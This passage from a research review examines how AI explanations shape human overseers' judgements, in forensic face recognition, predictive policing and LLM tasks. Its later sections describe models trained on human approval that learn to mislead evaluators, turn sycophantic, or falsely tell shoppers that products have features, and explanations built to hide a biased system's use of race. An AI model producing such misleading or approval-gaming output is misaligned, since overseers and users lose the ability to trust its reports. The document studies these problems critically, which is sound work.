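Stewart and Kukucka tested whether suggestions have similar effects in face recognition. Their participants were 149 members of the public, not professional examiners. Each person did two simulated searches. In each search, they compared a surveillance picture of a criminal with three faces that a program had supposedly found. They rated how similar each face was to the criminal's and chose one of the three or none. All three faces belonged to presumably innocent people, so every identification was a mistake.

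The researchers randomly assigned each face a confidence score in one search and a piece of personal history in the other.

| Random detail shown with the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Confidence score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Confidence score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
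| In prison when the crime occurred | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The confidence scores changed how similar participants rated the faces but not which face they chose. Criminal history had a smaller effect on the similarity ratings, but it roughly doubled a face's share of the identifications. A record showing that the man was in prison at the time of the crime did not make participants less likely to identify him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that many participants noticed he had been in prison but missed the dates.

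This does not show that histories persuade people more than scores do. The search with scores used white faces and the search with histories used black faces. Most participants were white, so the search with histories may have been harder for them. All three scores were also high, and a person told that the program was 84% confident in one face and 98% confident in another might reasonably consider both. In the search with scores, 74% of people identified somebody, compared with 57% in the other search. High scores might encourage people to pick someone, but the experiment can't test this because it had no condition without scores. Only 21 participants made fewer than two errors in a six-item attention check, and this inattention probably weakened the effects.

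Professionals might do better, but training and experience do not reliably prevent errors. Stewart and Kukucka cite error rates of around 30% for professional examiners on simulated face-recognition tasks. A US government report found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. In the one study that directly compared experts' and novices' susceptibility to bias, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. One possible safeguard is to withhold such information until the examiner has recorded a first judgement.

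### Police officers and predicted crime spots

Unlike these experiments, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025) varied the explanation that came with a computer's suggestion. It studied predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data and other information to suggest where officers should patrol. The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public.

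In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a spot to patrol. They then saw the AI's choice and had three minutes to make a final decision. One group saw only the AI's choice, and the other groups also saw a text explanation, a visual one or both. The explanations listed the factors behind the choice and the system's confidence and uncertainties. After each round, participants rated their trust from −100 (complete distrust) to +100 (complete trust).

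Officers who saw explanations that combined text and images gave an average trust rating of 60.98, compared with 41.23 for the other officers, but their decisions were no better. With 12 officers spread over four conditions, one or two unusually trusting people could have produced the gap, and it did not appear among the 180 members of the public. The public rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation, but no type of explanation changed their trust or improved their reliance on the AI.

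The design made improvement difficult. Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance which spots would count as correct, since nobody can know for certain where patrols would have done the most good. The AI was right in four of the eight rounds, the notes were right in five, and at least one of them was right in seven. Someone who always followed the notes would have chosen correctly five times, but the officers averaged four correct choices and the public three.

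The researchers also classed the AI as more trustworthy in four rounds and less trustworthy in the other four, based on the location data it supposedly had. It was right in two rounds of each kind, so judging its trustworthiness perfectly would not have helped a participant decide when to follow it. The officer's supposed expertise was a better guide to when the notes were right, which was in all four rounds where that expertise was high and only one of the others. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can look useful without helping people choose, but it provides little evidence about explanations that contain real clues to the AI's errors.

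Participants' comments suggest how some of them used the explanations. Half of the officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation, and some appreciated it when the AI agreed with them. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they just accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort would predict. One officer thought it was wrong in principle to train a system to do policing, an objection that no explanation would have answered.

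### Four principles for explaining face recognition

In the police experiment, researchers wrote the explanations from a template, so the explanations had no real model to describe accurately or inaccurately. In real casework, an explanation can be clear and popular but untrue. Phillips and Przybocki (2020), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, address this problem for face recognition in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*.

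Their first principle is that a system should give evidence or reasons for every decision. The second is that its users should be able to understand those reasons. The third, explanation accuracy, is that the explanation should describe how the system actually reached its decision. The fourth, knowledge limits, is that the system should decide only in conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. For example, a program built to compare front-facing faces should decline to compare two profiles.

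Phillips and Przybocki distinguish explanation accuracy, which is the same as faithfulness, from decision accuracy, which is how often the system's answers are right. If a system wrongly matches two faces, its explanation should show how it made that mistake. They also describe two ways in which the explanation of a right answer can be wrong. When a system correctly identifies a car, its explanation might be that the object has two legs and three wings, which nobody would believe. Or the explanation might be that the object is the right size and has four wheels, which would fool a reader if the system had really recognised a similar car from its training images.

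The institute later published a version for AI in general, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). It points out that the first two principles do not require an explanation to be true to the system. A developer could satisfy both with a fluent but made-up explanation. Phillips and colleagues also accept that accuracy and clarity can conflict, since a short explanation that a lay reader understands may leave out much of what the system did.

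Phillips and Przybocki wrote in 2020 that researchers had no established measures of explanation accuracy. They describe a system that explains how it identifies bird species. Its developers tested the explanations by asking experienced birdwatchers to judge them. Like scoring heat maps against radiologists' outlines, this tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Explanations of face recognition are harder to judge, because people do not reliably know which features they use to recognise someone. An examiner may therefore reject an accurate explanation because it cites a feature that seems odd.

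Different readers also need different explanations. Phillips and Przybocki suggest that an officer deciding whether to bring in a suspect for questioning needs only a minimal explanation, while a detective needs more to support an arrest. A jury may need a plain account of how well the system performs in similar situations. A convicted person preparing an appeal may want every detail of the match, and Europol's case for explanations depends most on that person's needs.

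The principles are requirements for a good system, and neither document tests whether following them improves decisions.

### From jurors and examiners to AI overseers

The size of the animation effect in mock trials does not transfer to overseers. Students who read a transcript give one verdict on one case and never learn whether it was right. Real jurors also hear opposing lawyers challenge each other's evidence, and they deliberate as a group. An overseer often works alone, with nobody to argue against the AI's explanation, and may judge hundreds of cases a week. Without an opponent, explanations could be more persuasive than courtroom pictures, but long experience with the same system could make them less persuasive.

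The photograph experiments suggest that it may matter whether the AI explains every answer. If every film comes with a heat map, the map doesn't make any one answer stand out. But many systems mark an image only when they find something, so an overseer sees some answers with pictures and some without. In the experiments, photographs made claims seem truer when they appeared with some claims and not others. No experiment described here has tested whether heat maps have the same effect.

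Results from forensic examiners carry over better because examiners, like overseers of AI, repeatedly judge difficult images with suggestions from a computer. The main difference is in which influences count as errors. An examiner comparing two prints should ignore a suspect's confession, because it isn't evidence of whether the prints look alike. But an AI's answer is usually real evidence about the image, so it is sensible for an overseer to give it some weight. Experiments with random scores or shuffled lists show that people respond to suggestions, but only experiments that compare accuracy with and without the AI can show whether the response does harm.

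Overseers may also get feedback, and Stewart and Kukucka note that experience improves accuracy only when people learn whether they were right. Feedback on an AI's errors can be very slow. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 films a week with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and later learns the true diagnosis in one case out of ten. The radiologist then discovers about one AI error a week. If 60% of the AI's errors come with a convincing explanation, estimating that share to within 15 percentage points takes about

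1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.15² ≈ 41

errors, or most of a year. The developer may have replaced the model by then.

A fingerprint examiner may never find out who left a print. An engineer finds out much sooner that a coding agent's change was faulty if it crashes the program, but not if the fault is silent. In predictive policing, feedback can even be misleading. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research on loops in which software keeps sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate. Officers record the crimes they find there, and those records make the next prediction look right.

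## What written explanations do to a reader's judgement

In most experiments that compare an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus a written explanation, readers who see the explanation accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. The main exception is law-school admission questions, where explanations from a language model helped people in one experiment both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Explanations may help when they give the reader an easy way to check the answer, but the evidence for that is indirect and partly contradictory.

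### More agreement, right or wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the LSAT experiment described earlier alongside two easier tasks, in which people judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive. The explanations were highlighted words in the reviews and one- or two-sentence arguments for the LSAT questions. The control group saw the AI's answer and confidence but no explanation. On the beer reviews, as on the LSAT questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with an explanation did 5% better than the control group when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that they relied on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes.

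Language models now add a paragraph of explanation to most answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people, who answered factual questions such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious AI called Theta gave each person an answer, with or without an explanation. The researchers had told ChatGPT to write one explanation defending the right answer and another defending the wrong one, so neither could describe how an AI had arrived at its answer.

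| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when it was right | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when it was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% |

People followed wrong answers more often than right ones even without an explanation, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The explanations helped on average, raising accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. They would therefore benefit the average reader of any AI that is right more than about 30% of the time. But readers couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The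 explanations also left most people with no wish to ask anything further, which matters because an overseer's job is to keep asking questions.

If ordinary text has this effect, more persuasive text might have a larger one. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) with 320 people in eight groups of 40. Four groups read short profiles of secondary-school students and judged whether each would pass a course. The other four read profiles of adults and judged whether each earned more than $108,000 a year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, made a prediction for every profile. In each task, one group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw either a neutral, a mildly persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. Everyone judged 20 profiles and learned after each one whether they were right.

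For the extreme version, the researchers told GPT-4o to write in the style of propaganda and logical fallacies. It described one 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". All the explanations argued for the prediction GPT-4o had actually made, so the experiment did not cover text written to deceive.

Marusich and colleagues preregistered the predictions that more persuasive text would lower accuracy, raise reliance, and make people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. None of these predictions held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation (p = .44), and they found no sign that the explanations changed how well confidence tracked accuracy. Neutral text raised reliance significantly over the prediction alone (p = .03). The mildly persuasive text had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme text didn't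 push reliance any higher. Perhaps the propaganda put readers off. People took much longer to decide after reading it.

It is slightly odd that accuracy stayed flat. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so people who followed it more often should have scored a little higher even if they followed it blindly. Suppose agreement with right and wrong predictions both rose by five points. In a yes/no task, accuracy would change by

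0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points.

For accuracy to stay the same, agreement with wrong predictions would have to rise 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as agreement with right ones. An exploratory analysis points in that direction. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right, and explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. But an experiment of this size could have missed a two-point gain in accuracy, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence that the explanations made people less discerning. About 30% of people scored higher than the AI in both the prediction-only and neutral groups, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two persuasive groups, but those differences could be due to chance.

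### Longer text and more confidence

Reading an explanation should at least help an overseer judge whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each participant 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others were trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

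On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues selected them so that the models' own confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and the models got only about half of them right. Someone who knew that chatbots usually do better could reasonably have expected higher accuracy and would have looked overconfident in this experiment.

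A second measure avoids that problem because it depends only on how answers rank by confidence. It is how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who had read the explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, which Steyvers and colleagues calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, scored 75% to 78%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

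In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a degree of certainty, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, scoring 54% with the long version and 57% with the briefest.

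Readers judged an answer less likely to be correct when the text began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and people's estimates in those cases were closer to the truth. The result is promising, but it is a simulation from existing answers, since nobody in the experiment read matched explanations throughout. The approach also needs a model whose confidence is informative.

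People rarely knew enough to make up for what the text left out. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persuasion Paradox* that text explanations had little effect on accuracy in one task and a large effect in another. The first task was a visual puzzle in which people chose the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes from eight candidates. In the first experiment, 27 people solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their own answer at each stage. The explanation was either text from Claude 3.7 or an occlusion heat map.

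People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and barely changed, to 48.8%, when they saw its explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly moved when they saw the answer (3.66 before, 3.61 after) but rose significantly to 3.81 when they saw the explanation. These averages combine text and heat-map explanations, so they do not isolate the effect of text. People with the lowest confidence in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest confidence.

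The second experiment gave ten puzzles each to 100 people in five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten. People who saw its answer with a text explanation accepted 84.2% of its right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Putting these figures into the formula for team accuracy gives

0.6 × 0.842 + 0.4 × 0.162 = 57.0%.

People who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%. The group that also saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the smallest share of any group, so the answer-only group must have corrected at least that share. Given its score, the answer-only group can have accepted no more than about 78% of the right answers. The explanations therefore raised agreement with right answers by at least six points but did not help people correct wrong ones. Both groups would have scored higher, at 60%, by always following the AI. Another group saw the probability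 the AI gave to each of the eight candidates. This group accepted 75.8% of right answers, corrected 37.5% of wrong ones and scored 60.5%.

#### What changed in the revision

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Cohen and colleagues concluded that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on the puzzles. In their revision, the difference in error recovery is not significant (p = .055). The original test gave p < .001, but the paper reported the same test statistic for error recovery and for accuracy, which is very unlikely to be right for both. The test also compared six groups, although only five groups of people took part. The sixth was a rule that the researchers applied afterwards to the answers of the group with probabilities. It accepted the AI's answer if the AI's top two probabilities were more than ten points apart, and otherwise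 kept the person's. The rule scored 69.5%, and in the revision the researchers treat it only as a benchmark.

A result of p = .055 does not show that text is harmless, because each group had only 80 chances to correct an error. The group with text corrected 13 errors, and the group with probabilities corrected 30. The more serious weakness is that the groups solved different puzzles. The researchers wanted every group to see six right and four wrong answers without faking any, so they picked a separate set of puzzles for each group. The group with text saw answers from Claude, the group with probabilities saw answers from a specialised image network, and the prediction-only group saw some of each. If Claude's mistakes were more believable than the network's, people would have corrected fewer of them regardless of the explanation.

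#### The law questions

For the second task, 80 people in four groups of 20 answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prediction only) | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Text by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Text by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
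| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's text raised accuracy by 24 points. The formula divides this gain into two parts:

0.6 × (0.892 − 0.625) ≈ 16 points from accepting more right answers, and

0.4 × (0.475 − 0.275) = 8 points from correcting more wrong ones.

Persuasion could account for the 16 points but not the other eight, because text that only made people more inclined to agree would have lowered error recovery. Critics of explanations most need to account for those eight points.

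This experiment has limits too. Even with the best explanations available, the group with text corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers (38 of 80), compared with 22 for the prediction-only group. The paper again gives one test statistic for both accuracy and error recovery, so it is unclear how firm the difference in error recovery is, although follow-up tests confirm the gain in accuracy. The group with text beat the AI's 60% accuracy, but nobody answered the law questions without AI, so we can't tell whether the group also did better than people working alone.

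Cohen and colleagues also conclude that ratings of trust and clarity are poor predictors of performance, but the ratings they collected give this little support. People rated the probabilities highest for trust and clarity on the puzzles, and the language model's text highest on the law questions. In each task, people were most accurate with the highest-rated aid.

### How the reasoning is laid out

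Developers can present the same reasoning in several ways, and the most popular one may not be the easiest to check. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats. The problems involved school arithmetic, logic, and factual questions that required combining several passages. The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions.

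| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on correct text | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then execution | 13 people | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 people | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) |
| Ordered subproblems | 11 people | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
| Reusable template, filled in | 7 people | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) |
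| Direct answer | 3 people | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) |
| Several attempts and a vote | nobody | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) |

The last column counts only readers who named a particular step as wrong. Readers easily noticed that something was wrong in every format, catching 23 of 24 planted errors in the plan format and 22 of 24 in plain text, but with the plan format they had trouble finding the faulty step. A mistake in a plan shows up again when the model carries the plan out, so readers may have pointed to where its effects appeared. An engineer misled in this way would lose time looking for a bug in the wrong step.

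Lim and colleagues stress the mismatch between what people preferred and what helped them, but the counts behind it are small. People preferred the plan format by two votes, and its higher false-alarm rate comes from three extra false alarms. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.42 that chance alone would produce a split this uneven in false alarms. For locating errors, the probability is about 0.004, so that difference is harder to attribute to chance, although the test doesn't account for the same people judging several formats.

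One or two awkward errors could also have produced much of the gap, since each of these two formats had planted errors in only six solutions. None of the 12 readers who found the right step in the plan format correctly named the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. This suggests that the errors in the plan format were unusual in some way. The researchers also note that each format needed its own prompt, so the texts differed in length and wording as well as layout.

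People's preferences were partly accurate. They most often chose the subproblem format as making errors easiest to locate, and it came second on that measure. Readers rated plain text highest on average for reliance and ease of understanding. They felt the strongest need to verify an answer when it came without a reasoning section, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that an explanation makes people less inclined to ask further questions.

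### Does it depend on whether readers can check?

Fok and Weld's verifiability argument, that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer, accounts for much of this. The student and income profiles show it most clearly. In its neutral explanation for one student, GPT-4o noted that the student had never failed a class, had missed only two days and wanted to go to university. A reader could confirm these facts in the profile, but they added nothing to what it already contained, and some students who fit that description fail. Checking the facts shows that they are accurate but leaves the prediction as uncertain as before.

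Kim and colleagues' questions came closer to a real test by accident, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. A reader can catch that with simple division and no knowledge of geography. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. A flawed explanation was therefore safer than none, as it was in some of Kayser and colleagues' X-ray cases. But the contradictions arose naturally in just three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

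In the same experiment, some answers came with three links to sources. When there was no explanation, the links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. A usable check should have both effects, and the links had them even though people clicked one in only about 28% of cases. When a wrong answer had both links and an explanation, agreement rose back to 76.9%, and people clicked a little less often. The explanation seems to have replaced some of the checking that the links made possible.

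The law questions fit the argument because the text covered every answer option. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to say in a sentence or two how each of the four options related to the argument in the question. A reader who doubted the AI's choice therefore had notes on the other three, including the right one. This is like Fok and Weld's maze with a route drawn to every exit. For the puzzles, the prompt asked only about the best answer, so a reader who rejected it had seven options left and no notes on them.

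Cohen and colleagues prefer a different explanation. They argue that law questions and text are both verbal, whereas a reader of the puzzle explanations must turn sentences into shapes and hold them in mind. Both accounts may be right, but the experiments cannot separate them because they changed the task and the contents of the text together. A study would separate them if it used the same law questions for all readers and gave one group notes on every option and another group an equally long defence of the AI's choice.

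Vasconcelos and colleagues expected little benefit from explanations in reading tests, where checking saves little work. Yet text helped a great deal on the law questions, which are close to such a test. On the same kind of question, people given the expert explanations scored 55.5%, far below the group given the language model's text. Cohen and colleagues took those explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they had brought no overall gain over showing the AI's confidence. So the kind of task cannot be what determines whether explanations help. One difference is that Bansal and colleagues had written a supporting argument for each wrong option, in the same tone as the argument for the right one. Such text is hard to use as a check because it makes the best case for whatever the AI picked.

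Whether readers find errors also depends on whether they try to check. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of people's accounts of how they had used the AI, and only 2% of those who did the LSAT questions mentioned using an explanation to check its reasoning. Lim and colleagues' readers noticed over 90% of planted errors in every format, but the questionnaire asked them which step, if any, was wrong in each solution. Their problems were also easier, and noticing an error is less demanding than correcting it, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, people in the other experiments could probably have found some of the errors they accepted if the task had told them to look.

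## When explanations are trained or chosen to persuade

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4o to write like a propagandist did not make people measurably less accurate, but a single instruction puts only weak pressure on a model. Developers also train models on what people approve of, and a product can generate several explanations and show only the one users like best. Neither practice requires an intent to mislead, though some people do ask for explanations in order to deceive the reader.

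In the best-known experiment on training, people approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained, but flaws in the training make it hard to tell how far the result applies to ordinary models. Experiments on deception show more clearly that explanations can lead people to trust a bad system or a false claim. The main counter-evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories, in which telling the model to be accurate removed most of the misleading effect.

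### Choosing the most convincing explanation

Selection alone can weaken an explanation as evidence. Suppose an overseer finds 50% of explanations for right answers convincing, and 10% of those for wrong answers. The ratio in the odds formula is 5, so a convincing explanation is good evidence. Now suppose the software writes ten explanations for every answer and always shows the most convincing one. The overseer sees a convincing explanation whenever at least one of the ten is convincing, and the rates become

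right answers: 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

wrong answers: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65.1%.

The ratio falls to about 1.5, although the model and its answers have not changed. The results below assume the AI is right 80% of the time.

| Out of 100 answers | One explanation | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, convincing explanation | 40 | 79.9 |
| AI right, unconvincing explanation | 40 | 0.1 |
| AI wrong, convincing explanation | 2 | 13 |
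| AI wrong, unconvincing explanation | 18 | 7 |
| **Share right when the explanation is convincing** | **95%** | **86%** |

An overseer who sees one explanation per answer may learn that answers with convincing explanations are right 95% of the time. That overseer will be overconfident once explanations are chosen to persuade, because the number of wrong answers with convincing explanations rises from 2 to 13.

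An unconvincing explanation, however, becomes a much better warning, because if even the best of ten attempts is unconvincing, the answer is almost certainly wrong. An overseer who knew about the selection could reject those answers and catch 7 of the 20 errors while losing almost no right answers. With single explanations, rejecting the unconvincing ones would catch 18 errors but also lose 40 right answers. This advantage disappears as the number of attempts grows. With 50 attempts, about 99.5% of wrong answers would come with a convincing explanation, and the overseer would learn almost nothing from it.

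The calculation assumes that the ten attempts are independent and that whoever chooses among them has the same taste as the overseer and doesn't know which answers are right. If the attempts are near copies of one another, the rates stay closer to 50% and 10%.

It also assumes that all ten attempts defend the same answer. If each attempt could reach its own answer, choosing the most convincing one would also favour right answers. With attempts that were independently right 80% of the time, the chosen answer would be right about 95% of the time. But models often repeat a mistake, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on one of Arcuschin and colleagues' geography questions. On such a question, choosing the most convincing attempt would mostly produce better arguments for the wrong answer.

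### Training on human approval

Training can build a similar preference into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Because the reward model is trained on human judgments, its scores can reflect the raters' mistakes. If raters tend to approve arguments that sound right, training rewards those arguments even when they are wrong.

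Researchers have studied this most closely for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters favour responses that match their own premises, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself, and training then increases agreement with false premises. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

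*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the main experiment on whether such training makes errors harder to catch. On two tasks, people judged outputs the model produced before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

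Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

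| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. In the first reading condition, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

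These figures also limit how much an evaluator's approval can count as evidence. The ratio in the odds formula is highest when evaluators approve every right answer, and it then equals 1 divided by the share of wrong answers they approve. With general preferences, training lowered this maximum from 2.1 (1/0.467) to 1.4 (1/0.702).

Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). In the reading task, they also marked more wrong answers as certainly right after training. The time limit probably contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read about a fifth of a passage in three minutes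 and had to rely on the model's argument for much of the rest.

Some of the usual signs of error also became rarer. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, such contradictions helped readers resist wrong answers. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

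Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct rather than to win approval. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the harm.

#### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

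They then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with general preferences. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason step by step, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, the model barely learned to do better than chance. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been too long for the model's input.

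According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The paper doesn't mention this choice.

The critique does not overturn the finding that human evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment. A more accurate model could still make its remaining errors more convincing. For example, if wrong answers fell from 50 in 100 to 28 while evaluators' approval of them rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, evaluators would approve about 20 wrong answers per 100 answers instead of 23. That would be a small improvement overall, but each error would be much harder to catch.

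The original experiment is therefore best read as a test of what happens when training rewards persuasion and the model cannot learn the truth. This situation could also arise in practice if raters judge work they cannot check. The experiment is weak evidence about training in which the model has the information it needs and raters can often tell right answers from wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products.

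#### Evidence since 2024

Wen and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. These models were small when the paper appeared and are many generations old as of December 2026. Later research has found broadly similar results, but it also relies largely on small models.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. A customer asks for a product with some feature and can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of product details. After training on user satisfaction, the assistant claimed more often that the cheapest product had the feature. The share of conversations with this claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table did not show whether the product had the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that the product lacked it.

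The probabilities the model assigned to the facts did not worsen in the same way, so Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly weakened the link between those probabilities and what the assistant told the customer. Another language model classified the claims and no customers took part, so the test measures what the assistant wrote, not what people believed.

*RLHS* (2025) reports a study in which 200 participants shopped with the help of one of two models. The first was trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, when raters didn't yet know how things had turned out and could only reward an explanation for how it sounded. The second was trained on ratings that took simulated later consequences into account. Participants who used the second model were significantly more satisfied once they had found out more about their purchase.

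No sound experiment has yet trained a current model in the ordinary way and measured how often overseers approve its wrong answers before and after that training.

### Explanations meant to deceive

Experimenters have more control when they study deception, because they know the true answer and the intended effect in advance. In *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), the deception concerned a whole system rather than a single answer. The system used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Forty-one law students saw either the system's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations of them, then said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

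| What the students saw | Share who trusted the system |
|---|---|
| The actual rules, including race and gender | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| Explanation without race, gender or that history | 70% |
| Explanation with that history but without race or gender | 88% |

The relevant history was previous jail time and missed court dates, which the students had picked in a survey as the most appropriate factors. The actual system did not use them. The students knew that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanations did not mention race or gender still trusted the system.

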